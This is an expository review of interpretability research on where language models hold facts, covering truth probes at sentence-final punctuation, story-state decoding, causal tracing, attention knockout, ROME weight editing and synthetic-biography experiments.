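Researchers who study whether a model represents a statement as true often read the hidden state at its final full stop. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give evidence for that choice. They asked the model to label the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding one from a prompt where "Toronto" replaces "Chicago", making the statement true. In LLaMA-2-13B, the answer shifted toward "TRUE" when they replaced states at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, or at the end of the prompt. The effect at the end of the statement suggests that the model has combined the city and the country there, before the request for a label.

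A full stop also has a practical advantage over the last word. When Marks and Tegmark plotted hidden states from the last word, statements ending in "China" sometimes formed a cluster whether or not they were true. The choice of punctuation mark seems to matter little. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a 2026 study of such probes, ending the prompt with a colon instead of a full stop hardly changed the direction that separates true from false.

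Marks and Tegmark next trained probes at the full stop of statements about cities, including negated ones. They then added each probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of false statements about the meaning of Spanish words. An effect of 0 means the model's answer didn't change, and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements.

| Probe, on LLaMA-2-13B | False to true | True to false |
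|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The two probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well, yet one direction affects the answers far more than the other. Accuracy at a token is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction the probe found. A difference of averages computed from texts that had probable or improbable endings but contained no facts had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, so some of the information the model uses at the full stop may be about plausibility rather than truth.

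A probe trained at the end of statements can't be used to find where else the model represents their truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* shows that such probes make confident predictions at "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence contains a claim.

### Word identity and sentence structure

McCoy and colleagues compared a change at one token with a change at every token that should be affected. They approximated each hidden state as a sum with one term for each word so far:

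$$h \approx W \sum_i (f_i \otimes r_i) + b$$

Here the vector $f_i$ represents a word, the vector $r_i$ represents its role in the sentence, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the term for "polite" describing the object and added the term for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS-20b then mostly responded as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended response 90 percent of the time.

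Editing only the word's own token still worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but much less well for moving a word to a different role. So a word's identity is mostly local to its token, while its relation to the rest of the sentence is spread over several tokens. "The economists are polite" depends on such a relation, so a probe on a single token might miss it.

### Mary and the football

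The sentences so far stated their facts outright. Liu read the final punctuation mark of each sentence in stories where a fact may follow only from several sentences. The stories come from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks, and each has four people, three objects and six rooms. Liu's example has Mary carry a football from the kitchen to the garden. With a room filled in for the last step, it runs as follows:

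| Sentence | Mary is in | Who holds the football | The football is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is in the kitchen | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| Mary picks up the football | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| Mary goes to the garden | garden | Mary | garden |
| Mary puts the football down | garden | nobody | garden |
| Mary goes to the office | office | nobody | garden |

The third sentence moves the football without mentioning it. The last one must leave it where it is, although Mary moves again.

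One approach is to train a probe on the last column directly. The linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned earlier does this, reading one full stop at a time. The other approach is to decode the two middle columns and derive the last one by a fixed rule. If $P_{p,t}$ is the location of person $p$ after sentence $t$, and $H_{o,t}$ is the holder of object $o$, the object's location is

$$O_{o,t} = \begin{cases} P_{H_{o,t},\,t} & \text{if somebody holds } o \\ O_{o,t-1} & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

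After the third sentence, Mary holds the football and is in the garden, so the football is in the garden. After the fifth, nobody holds it, so the rule repeats its previous location.

This division helps only if the decoder also links the sentences. For each person and each object, Liu's decoder scores whole sequences of states, one state per sentence. Going from state $j$ to state $k$ at sentence $t$ adds this amount to the total:

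$$u_t(k) + A_{jk} + B_t(j,k)$$

The term $u_t$ scores the new state using the hidden state at full stop $t$. The matrix $A$ holds fixed scores for passing from one state to the next, so it can capture people's tendency to stay where they are. $B_t$ adjusts those scores for the current sentence. For Mary's location, it should favor a change to the garden from any room at "Mary goes to the garden", and no change at a sentence about John. The first state has no predecessor, so a fixed starting score replaces $A$ and $B_t$.

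| Decoder | Object locations correct |
|---|---|
| Linear probe for object locations | 42.0% |
| People and holders decoded sentence by sentence, then the rule | 46.2% |
| The same, with fixed transition scores $A$ | 67.4% |
| The same, with scores $B_t$ that depend on the sentence | 98.1% |
| The same, using only the text so far | 97.3% |

The decoder that scores 98.1 percent chooses the best sequence for the whole story, so later sentences can affect how it decodes earlier ones. The last row shows the score without that advantage, which is less than one point lower.

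The decoder combines facts from different full stops, so neither figure shows that a single full stop holds the football's location. After the fifth sentence, it gets "garden" from the third full stop, gets the fact that Mary let go of the ball from the fourth, and connects them with a hand-written rule. Liu also trained the decoder on the correct locations of people and the correct holders. It named people's locations correctly in 50.9 percent of cases when it used one full stop at a time, and in 98.7 percent with the links between sentences.

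The choice of language model seems to matter little. Vectors from five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters all gave between 97.2 and 98.7 percent, and the words' starting vectors did just as well. A full stop evidently lets the decoder identify what its sentence reported, and the decoder can work out the rest. Single-token probes worked better at the final token of Tang and colleagues' box questions, where the model needs the contents of one box to predict the next word.

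### Copies and complementary parts

One can test whether several tokens hold copies of a fact or only parts of it by training one probe on position A, another on position B and a third on both together.

| A alone | B alone | Both together | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | no better | two copies |
| good | poor | no better than A | the fact is at A |
| poor | poor | good | complementary parts |

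In the story, A could be the full stop after Mary picks up the football, and B the full stop after she goes to the garden. If A holds only "Mary has the football" and B only "Mary is in the garden", both are needed to locate the football. But B could also hold the complete answer, since it can attend to the earlier sentence. In TextWorld, the T5 probes recovered relations equally well from one entity's mentions and from both entities' mentions, which fits the first row.

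Information theory makes the distinction more exact. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided what several sources reveal about a variable into redundant and synergistic parts. For two sources, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, speak of shared information $S$, which both contain, unique information $U_A$ or $U_B$, which only one contains, and complementary information $C$, which is available only from the two together. If $Y$ is the fact, then

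$$I(Y;A) = S + U_A, \qquad I(Y;B) = S + U_B, \qquad I(Y;A,B) = S + U_A + U_B + C$$

Subtracting the first two from the third gives

$$I(Y;A,B) - I(Y;A) - I(Y;B) = C - S$$

The three measurements give only the difference between complementary and shared information. If a fact is partly copied across positions and partly split between them, the two effects can cancel, and each position then appears to hold a separate piece. The result is clear only in extreme cases, such as when two probes each perform at chance but succeed when combined.

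Noisy copies of a fact can look like complementary parts of it when probed, because combining them averages out errors. If three positions each give the right answer 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right in about 90 percent of cases. A probe on two positions also has more inputs than a probe on one, which makes their performance harder to compare. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this second problem by giving both probes inputs of the same size. One probe receives position A and a row of zeros, the other receives positions A and B, and the difference in performance measures what B adds to A.

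Adding positions can lower a probe's accuracy. In *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026), the best single position for one binding feature in Llama 3.2 gave 72.2 percent accuracy in each of two layouts. Using more positions raised accuracy to 76.6 percent in one layout but lowered it to 66.2 percent in the other. More positions can't contain less information, so the drop must come from the probe, which perhaps had too many weights to fit.

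A linear probe on both positions may miss a fact that is split between them. If A stores who holds the football and B stores where a person is, finding the football requires matching the holder at A with the person at B. A more flexible probe can make that match, but it might then be doing the reasoning instead of the model. The same probe should therefore also be run on the words' input embeddings, and only its improvement over that baseline should be credited to the language model. Liu's decoder did no better on the model's internal vectors than on the input embeddings.

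## Where does a fact learned in training appear when a name is read?

The stories about keys, boxes and footballs contained every answer, but to complete "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to get "Apple" from its weights. Each layer applies the same weights at every token position, so the fact could enter the hidden states at "Beats", at "Music", or only at "by", where the model has to produce the answer. In experiments on older GPT models, the fact usually entered at the last token of the name.

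### Corrupting the name and restoring one hidden state

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. They used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt, and the researchers save every hidden state.
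2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the name's tokens, so the model can hardly tell what the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, then let the model compute the rest.

Let $P_*$ be the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run and $P_{*,i,\ell}$ the probability after restoring the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. The effect of that hidden state is

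$$\mathrm{IE}_{i,\ell} = P_{*,i,\ell} - P_*$$

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL can recall, adding noise to the tokens of the name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the layer 15 hidden state at the last subject token (the final token of the name) raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed, even though the name's other tokens remained corrupted. Restoring hidden states at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

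Meng and colleagues also restored the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward blocks separately, ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. In another test, they restored a hidden state but kept the feed-forward blocks above it at their corrupted values. Hidden states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. The low layers therefore seem to identify the name, and feed-forward blocks in the middle layers add the information needed for the answer. Results were similar for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

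### When an earlier token decides

The decisive token can come before the end of a name. Meng and colleagues compare two prompts that should both lead to "Microsoft". The lookup takes place at the last letter of NTFS, a file system, but at "Windows" in Windows Media Player, where the final words hardly matter. Similarly, the model doesn't need the word "Electric" to recall that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo.

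When a left-to-right model reads "Windows", it has no access to the rest of the name, but Microsoft is a good answer for most names that begin this way. The model can look up a fact as soon as it has read enough of the name.

A third exception may not involve recall. The model's answer for where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mainly on the word "Madame", and a French title is a good reason to guess a French city. In another prompt, the model seems to use the word "performing", which is outside the name, to guess that somebody played the piano. Causal tracing finds the hidden states that restore the right answer, whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it.

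### What builds up at the last token of the name

Causal tracing doesn't show what the restored hidden state contains. Geva and colleagues examined this in GPT-2 and GPT-J by passing hidden states from every layer through the model's output layer, which normally turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. For "Iron Man", the 50 most probable tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

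To count such words automatically, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, split them into tokens and removed common words and word fragments. The remaining tokens form a set $A_s$ of likely attributes of subject $s$. If $T_{50}$ is the set of the 50 most probable tokens, the attributes rate is

$$\frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}$$

so a hidden state with 20 of its top 50 tokens in $A_s$ has a rate of 40 percent.

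The rate at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher than at the first token of the name, the token after the name or the end of the prompt. Some of this information is present before the first layer, since the best starting vector among a name's tokens had an average rate of 19.3 percent in GPT-2 and 28.6 percent in GPT-J. To find the source of the rest, Geva and colleagues zeroed the contributions of ten consecutive layers and found that most of it came from the feed-forward blocks in early layers, somewhat lower than the middle layers identified by causal tracing.

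The attributes rate measures how strongly the top tokens are associated with the entity, whether or not they are true of it. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". A high rate therefore means that the hidden state encodes many related words, and the model still has to select the right one.

### Blocking attention to the name

Geva and colleagues traced this selection with attention knockout. They blocked the prompt's last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens by setting those attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts it had answered correctly, blocking attention in nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

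Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect was largest in earlier layers. So the end of the prompt receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

These results led to a three-step account of recall. In the example, early layers first enrich the hidden state at "Music" with many words related to Beats Music. Next, the information that the answer should be an owner reaches the last token. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract "Apple" from the hidden state at "Music". Geva and colleagues saw this extraction in about 70 percent of predictions. The heads' weights often contain links between subjects and attributes,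 so the model stores such knowledge in attention heads as well as in feed-forward blocks.

Attention knockout blocks only direct connections, and only in a few layers at a time. Information about the subject can still reach the end of the prompt through a token in between, so the 60 percent doesn't measure everything the model gets from the name.

The order of the steps seems to hold beyond GPT-2 and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measured when each kind of information begins to control the output at the last token, using four model architectures and eight families of prompts. Some prompts asked for facts and others for word forms or symbols. In all of them, the relation took effect in the middle layers and the specific answer only in the late ones.

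### Newer models

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, tested whether a linear probe can read facts from the last subject token in five newer Qwen, Llama and Phi models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each relation, such as a person's birthplace, they trained a linear map from the hidden state to the vector that the output layer uses for the first token of the answer. Then, for subjects not used to train the map, they ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to the predicted vector.

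The score was the mean of one divided by the rank of the right answer, so always ranking it first gives 1 and always ranking it second gives 0.5. At the best layer, the average score across models was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. Another test used three of the models and T-REx, a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and included only facts those models had learned. The right answer came first in 53 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always choosing the most common answer.

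The probes worked best 50 to 80 percent of the way through the layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that the models need far fewer layers at the name itself. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", took the hidden states at the name's tokens after some layer, and copied them unchanged into all the later layers. On average, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the right answer when the copying started at about layer 5 of 32, and Qwen3 8B when it started at about layer 8 of 36. A hidden state can therefore be enough for the model to answer correctly many layers before a linear probe reads the fact best, perhaps because the later tokens process what they receive from it.

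These hidden states weren't always sufficient. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the earlier hidden states at the name with those of another entity, Llama still gave the right answer in only 56 percent of cases and Qwen in 44 percent. In the other cases, the right answer depended on information that later tokens had taken from the name in earlier layers, so the name's tokens can supply a fact through more than one hidden state.

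*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models for single units in the feed-forward blocks that respond consistently to one entity across varied prompts. Most of these units were in early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one such unit stopped the model from recalling facts about its entity but left recall about other entities intact. For most entities, activating a single unit was enough for the model to recall correct facts, even when the prompt didn't name the entity. The effects were less clear in other model families.

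### Names of several tokens

In the news texts that Morand and colleagues used, 87 percent of names had at least two tokens, and the median was three. The last token can be as uninformative as the "t" in "Mandelbrot", which is split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t".

When a model had to reproduce a name from its last token alone, how common the name was mattered more than how many tokens it had. Access to the original sentence prevented most failures, raising the share of names that Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, reproduced from 64 to 93 percent. Even with the text available, the model reproduced at most 19 percent of arbitrary three-token sequences, so it treats names differently from other strings of words.

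A model can therefore leave part of a name at earlier tokens and fetch it by attention when needed. Recalling the facts may not depend on the spelling either. Hochman and colleagues tried to decode the full name from the last token at each layer needed to recall a fact. They succeeded for only 12.9 percent of facts in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen, although the models answered all of these prompts correctly. Another decoding method might recover more names, but a probe's failure to recover a name doesn't show that facts about the entity are missing.

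Learned facts can also appear at the end of a description. Morand and colleagues gave Phi-2 the words "The City of Lights iconic landmark" and decoded an entity from each token. They got "Paris" from the city's nickname and "Eiffel Tower", which the text never mentions, from "landmark".

### Models that read in both directions

Researchers usually cite the causal mask as the reason for reading the last token of a name. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, offer a way to test this reasoning. They have no causal mask, so the first token of a name can attend to the last.

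Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied causal tracing to two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and to two left-to-right models of similar size. All four had the same early peak at the last subject token. The peak was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with equal confidence. Dream could have inherited the peak, because its training started from the weights of a left-to-right model, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. So the causal mask can't be the only reason the last token matters.

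The attention mask seems to affect what the name's tokens contain. In "Beats Music is owned by", a left-to-right model processes "Music" before it reaches "owned". Its computation at "Music" can't depend on which fact the sentence will require, which is a good reason for it to collect many attributes there. A diffusion model can use the relation from the start, and Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that LLaDA does.

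They hid the subject's tokens instead of adding noise, then measured how much of the lost probability returned when they restored parts of the model. Restoring the first layer's attention and the feed-forward blocks of the next eight layers recovered 94 percent. Restoring only the attention recovered 24 percent, and restoring only the feed-forward blocks recovered 78 percent. They then limited what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer. That layer kept 84 percent of its effect when these tokens could attend only to the words for the relation, compared with 21 percent when they could attend only to one another.

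The first layer thus mixes "is owned by" into the hidden states at the name, and the following layers look up a fact for that combination. When Guo and colleagues hid the subject and showed the model the answer instead, the same process took place at the answer. Both kinds of model recall facts at the name, but LLaDA's hidden state there is specific to the question, while GPT-2's has to work for many possible questions.

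### What word statistics can explain

A probe may succeed at a name because of the words that tend to appear with that name in ordinary text. Words that appear with "Lyon" also tend to appear with the names of other French cities, which could be enough to place Lyon roughly on a map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this explanation on an earlier result by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from Llama-2's hidden states at the last token of each name.

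He trained the same kind of probe on static vectors, which are based on which words occur near each other and stay the same in every sentence. One version averages the vectors of the words in a name. Another has one vector for each Wikipedia article, so places or people that share a name already have different vectors. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

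| Vector | Latitude / longitude, $R^2$ | Median error | Year of death, $R^2$ | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vector for the entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B, last token | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B, last token | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

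Static entity vectors match Pythia's $R^2$ on coordinates and come very close to Llama-2 on years of death. Llama-2 is clearly better only at locating places. Its typical error there is less than a third of that of the entity vectors, and it orders places within a country better, though still poorly. Pythia's typical error is half that of the entity vectors, but its $R^2$ is about the same, so it must make some very large errors, which $R^2$ weights heavily.

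The probes mostly recover which country or century a name belongs to. A rule that is given only the right country and predicts the average position of its places scores 0.96 or higher, better than Llama-2. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every type of vector did worse on that continent than predicting the average position of its places. These results weaken the claim that Llama-2 has something like a map.

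They are less of a problem for the claim that learned facts build up at the last token of a name. Before the first layer, a probe on Llama-2's last token scores 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, about as well as one on averaged word vectors. At the best layer, it scores 0.88 for both. Averaging the starting vectors of all the name's tokens gives only 0.53 and 0.60, so combining the tokens this way isn't enough. The layers add information at the last token, even if it consists of associations. The static entity vectors also have an advantage because somebody has already matched each name to the right article, while Llama-2 has to identify the place or person from the tokens alone.

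In the newer models, the probes of Ravfogel and colleagues already score 0.44 for people before the first layer, compared with 0.69 at the best layer. A surname often suggests a nationality or a native language, so only the increase should count as recall. Causal tracing and attention knockout avoid this problem because they measure how changes inside the model affect its answer.

### Where tracing finds a fact and where an edit works

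Meng and colleagues also tried to change facts in the weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a memory. At the last token of "Space Needle", the block's units have a pattern of activity $k_*$, and $Wk_*$ is what the block adds to the hidden state. The researchers search for a vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block added it instead. They then change the matrix:

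$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes which patterns are common in ordinary text and helps keep the change from affecting other facts. Edits based on the last subject token carried over best to reworded prompts without changing answers about similar subjects, while earlier and later tokens gave worse results. This supports the location that causal tracing found.

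The support is weaker for layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J had learned and compared the layers where causal tracing finds each fact with the layers where ROME can change it. Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing found the fact, although one would expect them to if the model stores the fact there. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success. The tracing result alone explained 1.6 percent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total by only 0.1 percentage points.

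One reason is that ROME was more than 96 percent successful at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation.

This result concerns layers. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They add that comparing tokens fact by fact would give stronger evidence.

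Saying that a fact is "stored" in certain weights could mean that those weights supply the fact when the model runs normally, or that changing them changes the answer. Changing a layer's weights can change the answer even if that layer doesn't normally supply the fact, because every layer adds to the same hidden state and a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

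Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation. In both of their models, recalling a fact usually took several layers at the name. An edit might succeed at any step the recall has to pass through, whether or not the fact comes from there. For about 80 percent of facts, they also found a second set of layers, usually deeper in the network, that could produce the same answer. It's unclear whether the models use these backups when nobody interferes.

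The feed-forward weights might also be necessary for an answer without containing the fact. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 made-up subjects, with up to 16 facts for each. Each subject's starting vector came to contain all of its facts, and the feed-forward block only selected the one that answered the prompt. The researchers then froze the trained block and gave the subjects new starting vectors that encoded different facts. The model answered many questions about these new facts correctly. Real models can't rely on this method alone, because most names span several tokens that the model must combine first.

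An edit can also leave the reverse of a fact untouched. After ROME edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, the model can still answer "Space Needle" when asked for a landmark in Seattle, and changing that answer takes a second edit. Guo and colleagues designed their edits for diffusion models to cover both directions, and the share of reverse questions that LLaDA answered correctly rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent. For left-to-right models, published editing methods improve reverse answers by less than three points. The weights that ROME changes therefore help the model get from the tower's name to the city, while getting from the city's name to the tower depends on other weights.

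## Why do some models attach a fact to the name and others spread it over the text?

GPT-2, Llama and Qwen learned their facts from web text, which often repeats a fact about a well-known person or place in many wordings. Experiments on these models can't show whether this repetition causes facts to build up at the last token of a name, because nobody can retrain them on a version of the web that states each fact once. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people and generating all the training text themselves, so they could vary how the text presented the same facts.

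### A hundred thousand invented people

Each of the 100,000 people has a unique full name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, major, employer and city of work. A program draws the first five at random and independently, so knowing a person's major doesn't help predict their employer. The city of work is the city where the employer has its headquarters. A biography has one sentence per attribute, and the program picks the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the name appears only at the start.

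Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters only on these biographies, using each one about 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as which company Anya Briar Forger worked for, and tested it on questions about the other half. They had trained the model on the biographies of this second half, but not on any questions about them.

In the biographies, the model predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99 percent accuracy, but it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. Even that score overstates its ability to recall the facts. It got 33 percent of the birth dates, which always come right after the name, and these supply 5.5 of the 9.7 points. Always answering "New York, NY" for the city of work would add another 2.3. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the text,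 did no better however Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it.

When each person had five biographies with different wordings and sentences in random order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6 percent. The facts, the model and the amount of training were the same, so the model read each biography only about a fifth as often.

### Probing at six positions

Allen-Zhu and Li used position-based probing to find out what had changed inside the model. The probe reads the final layer's hidden state at six tokens, each just before one of the attributes. In the sample biography of Anya Briar Forger, all six are prepositions. The table shows, for the model trained on single biographies, how often a probe could read the employer and the city of work at each of the six tokens, averaged over people.

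| Token the probe reads | What comes next | Employer | City of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on", after "was born" | October 2, 1996 | about 2% | 15.4% |
| "in", after "early years" | Princeton, NJ | 1.2% | 15.4% |
| "at", after "faculty members" | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| "on", after "focus" | Communications | 2.4% | 13.0% |
| "at", after "professional role" | Meta Platforms | 99.5% | 69.1% |
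| "in", after "employed" | Menlo Park, CA | | 100% |
| Most common answer, no model | | 1.5% | 14.8% |

These scores count only the first token of an attribute, such as "Meta". Six positions and six attributes give up to 36 tasks, but the probe only has to predict attributes that the text hasn't stated yet, which leaves 21 tasks when the attributes appear in a fixed order.

The probe does no better than guessing at the employer until the token just before the employer's name. Its success there is unsurprising, because the model has to write "Meta" next. The city of work becomes partly readable at the same token, presumably because the employer determines the city.

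In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe predicted every attribute with at least 99.8 percent accuracy at the first position, before any of them appeared in the text.

The probe is only nearly linear, because it can also make a small change to the model's input:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_k\ \big(W\, h_p(E + AB) + b\big)_k$$

Here $E$ is the table of starting vectors, and $h_p$ is the final hidden state at position $p$ after normalization. The matrix $B$ contains two directions, and $A$ contains two numbers for each token in the vocabulary, so training can shift a token's starting vector only along those two directions. All the layers in between stay frozen. The model normally uses the hidden state at "on" to predict a date, and this change helps it adapt to a different task.

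The change passes through twelve layers, so the probe has more power than a plain linear one. But this can't explain the results, because the same probe finds nothing at the early positions of the model trained on single biographies. Allowing four directions instead of two made little difference.

### Why a memorized text doesn't answer the question

When the model trained on single biographies reaches "professional role at", it has already read the name, the birth date, the city of birth, the university and the major, always in the same words. With 67,200 possible birth dates, there are fewer than two people per date on average, and the date and city of birth together almost always identify the person. The model can therefore learn that somebody born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works at Meta without linking Meta to Anya's name.

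A model can recite Anya's biography perfectly by relying on her birth date and university to predict her employer. But a question about her employer contains only her name, not those other details. Allen-Zhu and Li call this way of encoding the employer "flawed logic".

Shuffling the sentences makes the shortcut unreliable because the employer sometimes comes first, when the model has read only Anya's name. Rewording makes the exact phrases unreliable too. Only the name comes before the employer in every biography, so the model has to link the two.

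*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence for this explanation. In one-layer models, tokens that the training text connected with more distinct objects received less attention (the correlation was stronger than −0.8). So attention goes to tokens that narrow down the answer, and in a fixed biography these need not be the name.

In the model trained on single biographies, the cue needed to retrieve a person's employer is spread over the text, but the employer itself is not. The employer can be read at only one of the tested positions before the text states it.

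### Reading the attributes from the name alone

Even the first position in a biography comes after words such as "was born on", which belong to the memorized text and may help the model. Query-based probing removes these words by giving the model only the full name between a start token and an end token. A linear classifier then reads the final hidden state at the end token. Training can again adjust the starting vectors, this time along 16 directions.

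This probe's accuracy closely followed the accuracy on questions across versions of the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning can teach a model to answer only if it already links the attributes directly to the name.

The probe reads the token after the name, and that token can attend to the whole name. The result therefore shows that the name is enough to retrieve the attributes, but not that they are already present at the name's last token.

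### Rewording without shuffling, and shuffling without rewording

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on texts less varied than the five reworded and shuffled biographies. The middle three columns of the table give the probe's accuracy at the first position, and the last column gives the accuracy on questions, all in percent.

| Biographies per person | Birth month | City of birth | Employer | Questions |
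|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 100 | 5.9 | about 2 | 9.7 |
| One, random order | 26.1 | 19.2 | 21.4 | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 100 | 44.6 | 5.5 | 41 |
| One wording, five random orders | 96.1 | 58.0 | 97.0 | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 96.6 |

Rewording alone made the city of birth much easier to read from the first position but hardly helped with the employer, which still came after four other attributes every time. Shuffling the same six sentences five times helped with both.

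In the second row, one shuffled biography made the employer easier to read, but the model answered fewer questions. The probe's score rose because shuffling puts any given attribute first in one case out of six, not because the model had tied the attribute more closely to the name. A probe that could read the city of birth only at the token just before the city would still score about 19 percent at the first position, including lucky guesses, and 22, 27, 35 and 51 percent at the next four. The actual scores were 19.2, 22.9, 28.5, 36.8 and 53.3 percent, so a single shuffled biography barely linked the city to the name. The model also lost its advantage on birth dates, which no longer always followed the name.

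Repeating the full name in every sentence also helps, even without shuffling. When five reworded biographies did this in the fixed order, the employer could be read at the first position in 98.1 percent of cases instead of 5.5 percent.

All these probes read only the last layer. Like the probes on box numbers, they could miss a fact that a model represents in a middle layer but not in the last. Such misses are unlikely to explain the main result, because the attributes were still present in the last layer of the models trained on varied text, and the models that failed the probe also failed the questions. They could still distort the intermediate scores.

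### When one attribute becomes the key to another

In the model that saw the full name in every sentence, a probe at the first position could read the city of work in only 58.8 percent of cases, much less often than the employer. The employer's name always came before the city and determined it completely, so the model could learn to predict Menlo Park from Meta Platforms instead of linking the city to Anya.

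Allen-Zhu and Li tested this dependence with another set of biographies. They grouped the sentences into three pairs and shuffled the pairs but not the sentences within them, so the birth date always came before the city of birth, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work. They then compared how well the probe predicted an attribute based on which of the other five had already appeared in the text.

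The second attribute of a pair was much easier for a probe to read once the first had appeared. This also held for birth date and city of birth, which are independent, so the fixed order is enough to create the dependence. Giving each person five such biographies reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A model can therefore attach some facts about a person to the name and others to a neighboring fact.

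### What well-covered people do for the rest

The web contains many texts about celebrities and few about most other people. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each to the original 100,000 people, who had one shuffled biography each. They trained the model on questions about the celebrities only. Its accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although that group's biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent.

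Both kinds of probe showed that the less-covered people's attributes had moved to their names too. Adding Wikipedia and book text instead of the celebrities' biographies didn't have this effect. The effect was weaker when the two groups' biographies differed in format, for example when only one group's text repeated the full name.

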